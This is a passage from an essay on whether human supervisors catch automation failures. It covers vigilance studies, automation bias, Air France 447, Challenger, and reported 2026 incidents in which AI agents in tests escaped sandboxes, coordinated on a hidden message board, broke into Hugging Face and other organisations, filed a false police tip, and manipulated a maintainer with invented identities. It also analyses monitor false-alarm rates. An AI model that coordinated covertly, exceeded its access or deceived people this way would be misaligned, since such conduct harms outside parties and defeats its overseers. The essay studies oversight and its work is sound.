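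The remedy depends on whether supervisors have become reluctant to report signals or less able to detect them. Reluctance is a fairly reasonable response to learning that signals are rare, and supervisors can be encouraged to report more, though they will also raise more false alarms. A real loss of sensitivity would need a clearer display or a rest. A simpler explanation is that people stop looking for a while and think about something else. *The vigilance decrement* notes that this is hard to distinguish from the other two in the data, because a daydreaming person reports neither signals nor flickers.

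### Taking over when the automation fails

After noticing a failure, the supervisor has to take over the job. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a car navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, helped people choose routes. Its role ranged from none, through offering suggestions, to making every decision. Then it failed, and the participants had to continue alone.

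People who had relied on the automation took longer to make decisions after it failed. They also had lower situation awareness, which means perceiving what a system is doing, understanding what that means and foreseeing what comes next. They perceived about as well as people who had worked manually, but understood less of what they saw. The problem was worst under full automation and milder when people had kept some part in the decisions. This happened within a single session, too short for anyone to lose a skill. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

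An older experiment by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel had a similar result. People detected a system's failures better when they controlled it by hand than when they monitored an automatic controller, according to Strauch's 2017 article, also called *Ironies of Automation*. People who only monitor a system have to see a change in how it responds, because they can't feel it as they would when steering.

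### Following the computer, and its silence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or the absence of an alert, over contrary evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the standard experiment on it in 1999. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulator on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that alerted them to these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

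Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid made errors of omission, missing an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 percent, although the correct information was on the screen.

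On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent, so overrating the aid did not cause these mistakes. The mistakes were more common among students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map. Apparently, a person can know that a system is unreliable and still leave the monitoring to it.

Students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If mistakes on those 12 events were about twice as serious as the others, the aid would have done more harm than good. With a real system, mistakes made when the aid fails probably are more serious, because automated aids tend to fail in situations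 their designers did not expect.

Professional pilots make similar mistakes. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who studied pilots of computerised aircraft, found that some "remembered" seeing confirming signs that had not been there. Investigations may therefore also go wrong, because a supervisor can honestly but mistakenly report having checked.

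### What laboratory tasks can show

In the student experiments, researchers assigned people to groups at random and gave both groups the same events, so the aid must have caused the large difference in missed events. An accident report can almost never establish that automation was the cause, because nobody knows what the same crew would have done without it.

These results are much weaker as estimates of how often professionals fail. A student earning course credit loses nothing by missing a gauge, and a few practice trials do not make anyone an expert, so the students probably performed worse than professionals would at work. But other features of the laboratory made the task easier than real supervision. In Skitka's simulator the aid failed on 12 of every 100 events, while a good industrial system may go years without a serious failure, which gives its supervisors far less reason to stay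 alert. The students also knew exactly which events to look for and which button to press, so nothing in the experiment resembled an emerging risk. A session of an hour or two also cannot show whether skills decay over a career.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the aircraft's computers received conflicting readings. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 a.m., and the automatic engine control disconnected within seconds.

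France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what happened next in its final report of 2012. The aircraft was flying level and the engines were working. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. The A330's computers normally prevent a pilot from stalling it, which means raising the nose so far that the wings stop producing enough lift. But that protection depends on reliable airspeed readings, and the computers had switched it off. The aircraft was stalling less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

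The crew had less time than that to intervene, because recovering from a stall uses up height. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection and had to work out what was happening from instruments that made little sense to him.

The stall warning made this harder. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and none of the pilots mentioned a stall. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated readings from the stall sensors as invalid and the warning stopped, even though the aircraft was now more deeply stalled. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed rose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Anyone who took silence to mean safety would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. However, the pilots had already failed to act on nearly a minute of continuous warning, so the silence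 alone can't explain the accident.

Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. The co-pilots had to fly by hand, without the usual protections, in conditions that the autopilot could not handle. According to the BEA, neither had been trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The disconnection set off an alarm and the pilots noticed it at once, so vigilance did not fail. But they did not understand what the aircraft was doing, a problem similar to that of the participants in Endsley and Kiris's experiment.

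A single accident can't show how common such failures are. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same type of aircraft and kept control, but few people have heard of those flights. The readings on Flight 447 recovered within about a minute, and the plane would probably have reached Paris if the pilots had held its attitude and engine power steady.

### Do skills fade?

The evidence above concerns attention and understanding over minutes or hours. Bainbridge also predicted that skills would decay over longer periods, and one of the few measurements of this comes from recent research in medicine.

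In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that may become cancerous. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795) before the program arrived and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) afterwards.

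A drop of six percentage points is large and unlikely to be due to chance. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so other changes over those months could have contributed. The centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795, and busier doctors may search less carefully. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, which is also below the earlier rate without it. A loss of unaided skill would not explain that, but different patients or a heavier workload might.

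Even if AI caused the decline, the endoscopists may have kept their skill but searched less actively when the program was off, because they were used to waiting for it to mark suspicious spots. Three months is a short time for someone who has done thousands of examinations to forget what an adenoma looks like. Searching less actively would be closer to automation bias than to a loss of skill, and perhaps easier to reverse. The study is a good reason to run a controlled trial, but weak evidence for the size of any effect.

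### Reviewing an AI agent's work

Software developers now spend much of their time reviewing code that AI agents have written. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two more, it had an obvious defect that made an automatic check fail. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. Participants had been told that the check covered only basic functions.

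Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study recorded an outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required check, but these extra steps often could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not show this. A participant had to think of entering a charge with an equal refund and checking whether the total came to zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 of the 71 cases, but in five of those the participant looked at the evidence and did not see what it meant.

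Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved about 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants did better just after an obvious defect. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

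The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and one participant said they tried less hard because the stakes were low. Success also ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, depending largely on how hard the defect was to find. The overall rate of 39 percent is therefore a poor guide to code review in general. Unlike Skitka's experiment, the study had no group that worked without an agent, so it can't show whether the agent made people worse at finding mistakes. It does show that people miss an agent's mistakes while feeling sure of themselves.

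### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on much of this research to make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that people who supervise AI agents gradually lose the abilities that supervision requires, and that the way companies build agents makes this worse.

Mitchell and colleagues begin their argument with what they call approval fatigue. An agent may ask its user to approve one action after another, and after enough requests the user stops reading them closely. The agent also produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anybody can review them. The user falls back on shortcuts and does less of the underlying work, so expertise fades and later mistakes become harder to spot. Finally, developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of the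 agent. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training could reward those qualities, and users would scrutinise the agent even less.

The support for these steps is uneven, as the table shows.

| Step in the argument | Evidence about agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests lead to careless approval | Users' and developers' own reports | Research on fatigue from repeated medical alerts |
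| Reviewers rely on shortcuts | Studies of software developers | Experiments on automation bias |
| Skill and critical thinking decline with use | Mostly self-reports | Chatbot users, medicine and older automation |
| Careless approval trains agents that are harder to oversee | None showing the whole loop | Studies of chatbots that flatter their users |

The best direct evidence is for the shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) studied how developers supervise coding agents and found that they improvise, from configuring the agent through to checking its work. Mitchell and colleagues cite this study for two of the shortcuts: developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and they assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. *Looks Fine to Me* found the second shortcut in a controlled setting. Dhanorkar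 and her colleagues describe their study as exploratory, and it is not fully independent of *Looks Fine to Me* because Passi co-wrote both.

The claim about declining ability rests mainly on analogy. One of the studies behind it measured the brain activity of people writing essays with a chatbot, which is a very different task from supervising an agent that changes files. Older automation is a closer analogy, because pilots and plant operators also watch a system act. But unlike an autopilot, an agent can explain its actions in ordinary language, which may help its user follow the work or may only make a wrong action sound convincing.

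"Oversight degrades the overseer" also somewhat misplaces the cause. In Bainbridge's account, people lose skill because they stop doing the task, and they would lose just as much if nobody asked them to supervise. A programmer who spends half the week reviewing an agent's code and the other half writing code might lose little. Testing the stronger claim about oversight would require measuring the same people's ability to find mistakes before and after months of supervising agents, and comparing them with people who had kept working by hand.

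Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The coding study offers some support to both sides. Participants resolved 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their results. They interpreted the evidence better but didn't check more often. Experience with agents in ordinary life, however, had not made people any better at this. People may adapt quickly if somebody tells them what they missed, but in ordinary work a missed defect may not surface for months, if it ever does.

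### What reduces these effects

Fairly simple changes can reduce several of these problems. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, an interruption by telephone or feedback about performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. Extensive practice also helps. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people repeated a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, after which their performance held steady throughout the session. Such practice helps people detect the signals they have practised, so it is of limited use against a danger that nobody has seen before.

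Training against automation bias has worked only in part. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Students who learned about the two types of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Telling students they must verify the aid's instructions had no reliable effect, and neither did displaying "Verify" beside each instruction or adding a second crew member. Organisations therefore can't safely assume that a second reviewer will catch what the first one missed. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt personally accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but attempts to impose accountability made no significant difference, perhaps because careful pilots are the ones who feel accountable.

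Designers can also leave people with part of the work. In an experiment described in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots tracked and monitored by hand while a computer helped with targeting. They responded faster on the monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer did all the targeting. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports results from 30 people who worked with different divisions of labour. Performance under normal conditions was best when the computer carried out the actions, but people recovered better from automation failures if they had been carrying out the actions themselves.

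Adaptive automation is meant to provide both benefits by handing a task back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with a flight simulation in which people monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks. For the first 40 minutes, they detected few of the automation's failures. Some groups then took over the engine task for 10 minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they detected significantly more failures than groups that had only monitored. Bainbridge had already suggested in 1983 that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. She also noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Trainers can at best teach general strategies for solving problems, and the experiments here provide little evidence of how well those strategies work when the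 danger is new.

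## Are people told of a new danger in time?

In most of the experiments described above, the evidence of a fault was on the screen, and people only had to look at it. Outside the laboratory, somebody must first have installed an instrument that responds to the danger. The software that sorts the data must then pass the reading on, and the reading must stand out from meaningless alarms and reach a person who recognises it. All of this takes up time in the intervention window.

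Warnings of a new danger fail in four main ways:

- Nobody installed a sensor for the danger, as with the water level over the core at Three Mile Island.
- Software or a routine procedure filters the signal out before anyone sees it.
- The signal arrives among so many false alarms that nobody follows it up.
- Somebody sees the signal and takes it for something harmless.

If no sensor detects a danger, investigators may find no trace of it from before it caused harm. A signal that was filtered out, lost or misread usually remains on file, and people who read it afterwards tend to wonder how anyone could have missed it.

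### The ozone readings

The hole in the ozone layer is the best-known story about a filtered signal. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that the ozone above their station at Halley Bay was thinning drastically each spring. By October 1984 the layer was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. They had measured it from the ground, with a type of instrument that dates from the 1920s. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over most of the planet since 1978, but NASA had not announced the thinning.

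NASA scientists who worked on the data, including Richard McPeters and Pawan Bhartia, say the software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as suspect and set them aside without deleting them, because nobody had reliably reported values that low (about 300 is typical). Their account differs from the popular one, in which NASA's computers threw the readings away as errors and the agency found the hole in its own data only after the British paper appeared. By their account, the team noticed in 1984 a surprising number of flags over Antarctica for the previous October. They checked the flagged readings against those from the South Pole ground station, which had reported about 300 units. The station's figure was wrong, but it made the satellite instrument seem to be at fault. The team eventually decided that the low readings were real and submitted a paper to a conference in the summer of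 1985, but Farman and his colleagues published first.

The NASA scientists had a reputation to protect, but the conference submission supports their account. If that account is right, the filter delayed the discovery by some months, and a mistaken cross-check delayed it further. Farman had also held back for a while, partly because NASA had far more data and had reported nothing. He took this as evidence that all was well, much as Skitka's students did when their automated aid gave no warning.

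The rule about 180 units was reasonable when the programmers wrote it, because most readings outside the known range come from faulty instruments. But a filter based on past experience also tends to classify the first appearance of a new danger as an error. Such a mistake can be corrected if somebody keeps the rejected readings and checks how many there are and where they cluster.

### Why most alarms are false

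An organisation could avoid filtering and pass every suspicious reading to a person. For rare dangers, this creates a different problem.

Suppose that an automated monitor checks the actions of AI agents and sends a human reviewer an alarm for each one that seems harmful. One action in 1,000 is harmful. The monitor flags 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The reviewer would therefore receive 5,085 alarms, with about 55 false alarms for each true one. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 424 hours, or more than ten working weeks.

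In general, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, d the share of harmful actions the monitor catches and f the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags:

false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − p) / (d × p)

The share of alarms that are false depends as much on how rare the danger is as on how good the monitor is. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, the same monitor would raise about 555 false alarms for each true one.

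A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but also miss more harmful actions. Such monitors typically score each action by how suspicious it looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some harmless actions score higher than some harmful ones, so any threshold high enough to exclude those harmless actions will also exclude those harmful ones. A human observer makes the same trade-off by becoming more reluctant to report signals. The table shows how this monitor performs at different thresholds, assuming that the scores follow the usual bell-shaped curves.

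| Threshold | Harmful actions caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 99,900 harmless actions | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99 | 27,400 | 277 |
| As in the example | 90 | 4,995 | 55 |
| Higher | 73 | 999 | 14 |
| Very high | 43 | 100 | 2 |

Only a monitor that is better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones can improve both figures at once. A second check on each alarm can also help. If an equally good and fully independent monitor examined the 5,085 alarms, about 250 false alarms and 81 true ones would remain, few enough for a person to review. But the two monitors together would miss 19 harmful actions instead of 10. In practice, two monitors also often make the same mistakes.

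People respond to alarms less often when many of them are false. In experiments published in 1995, James Bliss and his colleagues found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. In the example above, fewer than 2 percent of the alarms are true. Somebody who answered that share of them at random would deal with one or two of the 100 harmful actions. This extrapolates well beyond the alarms Bliss tested, which were true at least a quarter of the time, but many people have learned to ignore car alarms.

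Organisations also adapt to false alarms, sometimes by turning the alarm off. In August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill while approaching Guam at night, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. A ground system that warns controllers about low-flying aircraft should have raised an alarm about a minute before the crash. But the US Federal Aviation Administration had disabled it for almost all of the area around the airport because it produced too many false alarms. US investigators attributed the crash mainly to the crew's handling of the approach and listed the restriction on the warning system as a contributing factor.

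### Getting used to a warning: the Challenger decision

A warning sign may reach the right experts and still not alarm them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied such a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a history of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger with O-rings its engineers knew were unreliable.

Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all, but after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, analysed the damage and concluded that it was well within a safety margin, and the shuttle kept flying. When later flights came back with more damage, they repeated the analysis and accepted a wider range of damage. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", in which a group comes to accept departures from its own original standard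 because each step is small and nothing bad has followed the previous ones. In her account, the engineers and managers were following the official procedure for accepting a risk, not breaking rules to meet a schedule, and the procedure gave them reasons to be confident.

On the evening before the Challenger launch in January 1986, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. The forecast was around freezing. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. The engineers had struggled to show that cold was damaging the O-rings, because they concentrated on flights with damaged rings, and some of those had been warm. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the flights without damage, and found that rings had suffered heat damage on all four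 launches below 65°F but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

In an afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow disagreed with Vaughan. He argued that the decision was an exercise of power by managers, and that explaining it through culture obscured this. Vaughan's account also fits poorly with Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had not come to see the damage as normal. Six months before the accident, he warned in a memo that the rings could cause a loss of life. "Normalisation of deviance" is also hard to use for predicting accidents, though easy to diagnose afterwards, because organisations constantly accept small departures from their standards and few disasters follow.

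Vaughan and Perrow may both be right about different periods. Power explains the final evening well, since the people who objected lost the argument to people who outranked them. It explains the previous four years less well, when engineers themselves repeatedly judged the damage acceptable.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to attack only the test's targets and to have no access to the internet. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, lets readers follow almost day by day what the agents were doing and what the staff knew.

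| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages | No reported response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using the "message board" and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
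| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | A second alert led to an investigation, which found the takeover. Staff took the service offline |
| 7 July | | Staff restarted the cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No reported response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No reported response |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
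| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert at 12:03 UTC led staff to begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | Staff found evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face attack |

Staff had therefore seen a first sign about 46 days before the intrusion and received an alert two weeks before it. For most of that time, OpenAI had a way to detect signs of the danger, but the people who saw them did not understand how serious they were.

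OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the June run could continue. A likely reason is that the alert was for a port sweep, in which a program checks many possible entry points into computers on a network. This looks much like normal behaviour in a test that asks agents to attack computers. Any monitor of such a test would face a similar problem, because the harmful actions differ from the permitted ones mainly in their target.

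The July investigation was in many ways competent. Within two days, responders had found the takeover, removed the shared password that the agents had used, blocked the relevant weaknesses and notified the maker of the package software. But they treated the event as a known hazard, a software flaw. The emerging risk was that hundreds of separately running agents could find one another, share discoveries and keep looking for other routes. OpenAI states that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time. Yet the responders to the June alert had already identified the message board, so some people in the company had known this crucial fact for at least eight days without it reaching those in charge of the response.

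OpenAI says part of the difficulty was that agents' behaviour did not always fit its categories of security incident and safety incident. Recognising it could also require specialists from several teams. The people who study how models behave might have found the message board alarming, while a security team would naturally focus on the compromised server. The company has since set rules for which behaviours staff must escalate and who may stop a test.

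After the restart, the agents reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July. OpenAI therefore had little more than three days to stop the second escape before the data was taken, but it took more than 11 days to detect that anything was wrong. The alert that finally alarmed staff came from separate attacks on OpenAI's own systems. Without those attacks, the company might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, which had found an OpenAI address in its investigation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI staff did not realise their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

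According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack without outside help several days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. One advantage was that nobody was allowed to break into its servers, so it did not have to work out whether an attack was authorised.

This account may be unfair to OpenAI's staff, because the company's report describes the alerts that turned out to matter but doesn't give the number of others they investigated and correctly dismissed in those months. The June advice would look much worse if there were three or four than if there were hundreds, when stopping a test for each one would have been disruptive. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The decision to restart on 7 July is harder to defend than the June advice, because by then the staff knew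 that agents had taken over part of the research environment.

The agents posted too much for anyone to read as it happened. OpenAI gave Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt access to its records, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted over 70,000 messages and files, or about nine a minute on average. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and relied heavily on AI to read them. They warn that their data did not include all of the relevant communication.

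The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so a single message between them was a sign that the isolation had failed. Somebody who saw and understood the message that started the main board, a request for help with an impossible task, would not have needed to read the rest of the 70,000 messages to know that something was wrong.

### How long others took

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude, its AI model, had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest intrusion happened in April.

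Claude was told in the test instructions that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a contractor that built the tests, had left the connection open without either company knowing. In the most serious case, Claude obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic had kept transcripts of everything, but nobody was checking them for this problem. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs during the tests, or checking the connections beforehand, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

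Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. The methods were basic, such as exploiting weak passwords, so the attacker's skill does not explain the failure. Because neither side noticed the intrusions, they might have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not gone looking. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents, and asked whether anyone at either company had seen unusual activity before 23 July.

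In August, while gathering transcripts for outside investigators, Anthropic came across some that its first review had missed and found a fourth intrusion, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic, this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven test runs, so the first scan had flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for each of those runs. Signs of internet access are often innocent, so the rest were not all strictly false alarms, but no team of people could have read all the flagged transcripts.

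Anthropic also misread what it had found. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude had said it believed it was in a simulation. After a longer study, Anthropic concluded in September that Claude had tended to dismiss good evidence that the systems were real, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on its statements. The first explanation has persisted despite the correction. The Next Web still attributed the incidents to the environment in its report on the September study, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and wrote that "the model believed it".

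A smaller incident took almost as long to find. On 18 July an Anthropic model was testing its ability to interact with randomly chosen websites, one of which lets the public give the Philadelphia police information about unsolved murders. The model submitted a false tip there, posing as someone who might know about a case. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Their system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the detectives' vetting centre. The filter prevented harm, but also made it less likely that anyone in the department would look at the tip and ask where it came from.

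Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several such events and calls their real-world impact "minimal", which seems fair as a description of the damage. But the company took 72 days to learn that its model had contacted the police, so the small incidents matter nearly as much as the large ones as evidence about oversight.

| Incident | Started | Operator noticed | Delay | What drew attention to it |
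|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | 8–9 days | An alert about attacks on OpenAI's own systems |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three intrusions | April | 24 July | About 3 months | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | January | August | About 7 months | Gathering transcripts for outside investigators |
| False tip to the police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | An internal review |
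| UK AI Security Institute's test | 25 July | 28 July | About 3 days | An alert about data leaving the system |

### A reviewer who said no

The last incident in the table went better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, deliberately gave seven models internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond what the exercise allowed. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

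The maintainer had several advantages over most of the supervisors described so far. The change could not take effect until the maintainer approved it, so there was no need to react quickly. Maintainers of open-source projects also expect some strangers to offer them bad code. The AI agent and its invented supporters were new, but malicious code from a stranger is a known hazard, and the maintainer could respond adequately by refusing it, without knowing that an AI agent was involved. In the same incident, a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

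The institute's own staff were slower than the maintainer but faster than the companies. The agents' activity started on 25 July. Three days later, on the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute says this monitoring was general-purpose and not designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. They succeeded partly because Tor traffic is unusual enough that an alert about it is unlikely to be one of 55 false ones.

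One refusal does not show that reviewers are reliable. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the silent defects in an agent's code, even though no one was trying to deceive them. AISI itself says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### The incidents nobody noticed

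In nearly all of these cases, the evidence existed before anyone understood it, so recording more would have helped little. NASA had the flagged ozone readings, the shuttle engineers had the damaged rings, and the AI companies had their logs and transcripts. The evidence became useful when somebody had a specific reason to look at it, and that reason often came from outside the organization. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published an account of its own failure, and found the fourth intrusion because outsiders had asked for transcripts. OpenAI's staff confirmed their agents' role by comparing findings with Hugging Face.

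Some of the incidents also shared a cause. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a model belonging to Meta also broke into a real company, during a test that Irregular was helping to run. The newspaper quotes Meta as saying that the contractor had incorrectly allowed the model to reach the internet. Because one contractor's mistakes made the incidents at Anthropic and Meta possible, counting the incidents as independent evidence about how AI models behave would exaggerate what is known.

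A more basic difficulty is that the record contains only the incidents that somebody noticed. Reporting duties don't solve this, because nobody can report an incident they don't know about. Suppose ten incidents occur, and people notice five of them after a week each and never notice the rest. The published record then shows an average delay of seven days, which is misleadingly short. If the organisation later searches its old logs and finds a sixth incident after 210 days, the average rises to 41 days, so its record looks worse even though its detection has improved. Anthropic's delays are long partly because it searched further back than others, and a company that reports no incidents may not have searched.

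The record also leaves out successes. Maintainers reject bad code and operators stop misbehaving machines every day, but hardly anyone reports it. The maintainer's refusal became known only because the institute was investigating the agent on the other side. Published incidents therefore can't show how often human oversight succeeds, because they omit both unnoticed failures and routine successes. The Thiokol engineers had a milder form of this problem when they concentrated on the flights with damaged rings, which hid the effect of the cold.

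A systematic search of old records can fill part of the gap. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents that the company already knew about. If the search had only an even chance of finding each incident, it would have found all four just one time in 16, so its chance was probably higher. But its designers knew what those four looked like. The search began with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and would miss an incident that left no such sign. It also shows only that nothing else of similar severity turned up. Anthropic published the results on 9 September and learned about the false tip to the police 19 days later.

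## Once people notice a danger, can they still step in?

On 19 July 2026 OpenAI's staff received an alert that led them to stop their runaway test runs, but they took more than five and a half hours to begin. People who have noticed a danger may still fail to stop it. The danger may develop faster than they can respond. Their controls may not work, or they may not know which one to use. In other cases, so much may depend on the system that stopping it looks worse than letting it run.

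### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

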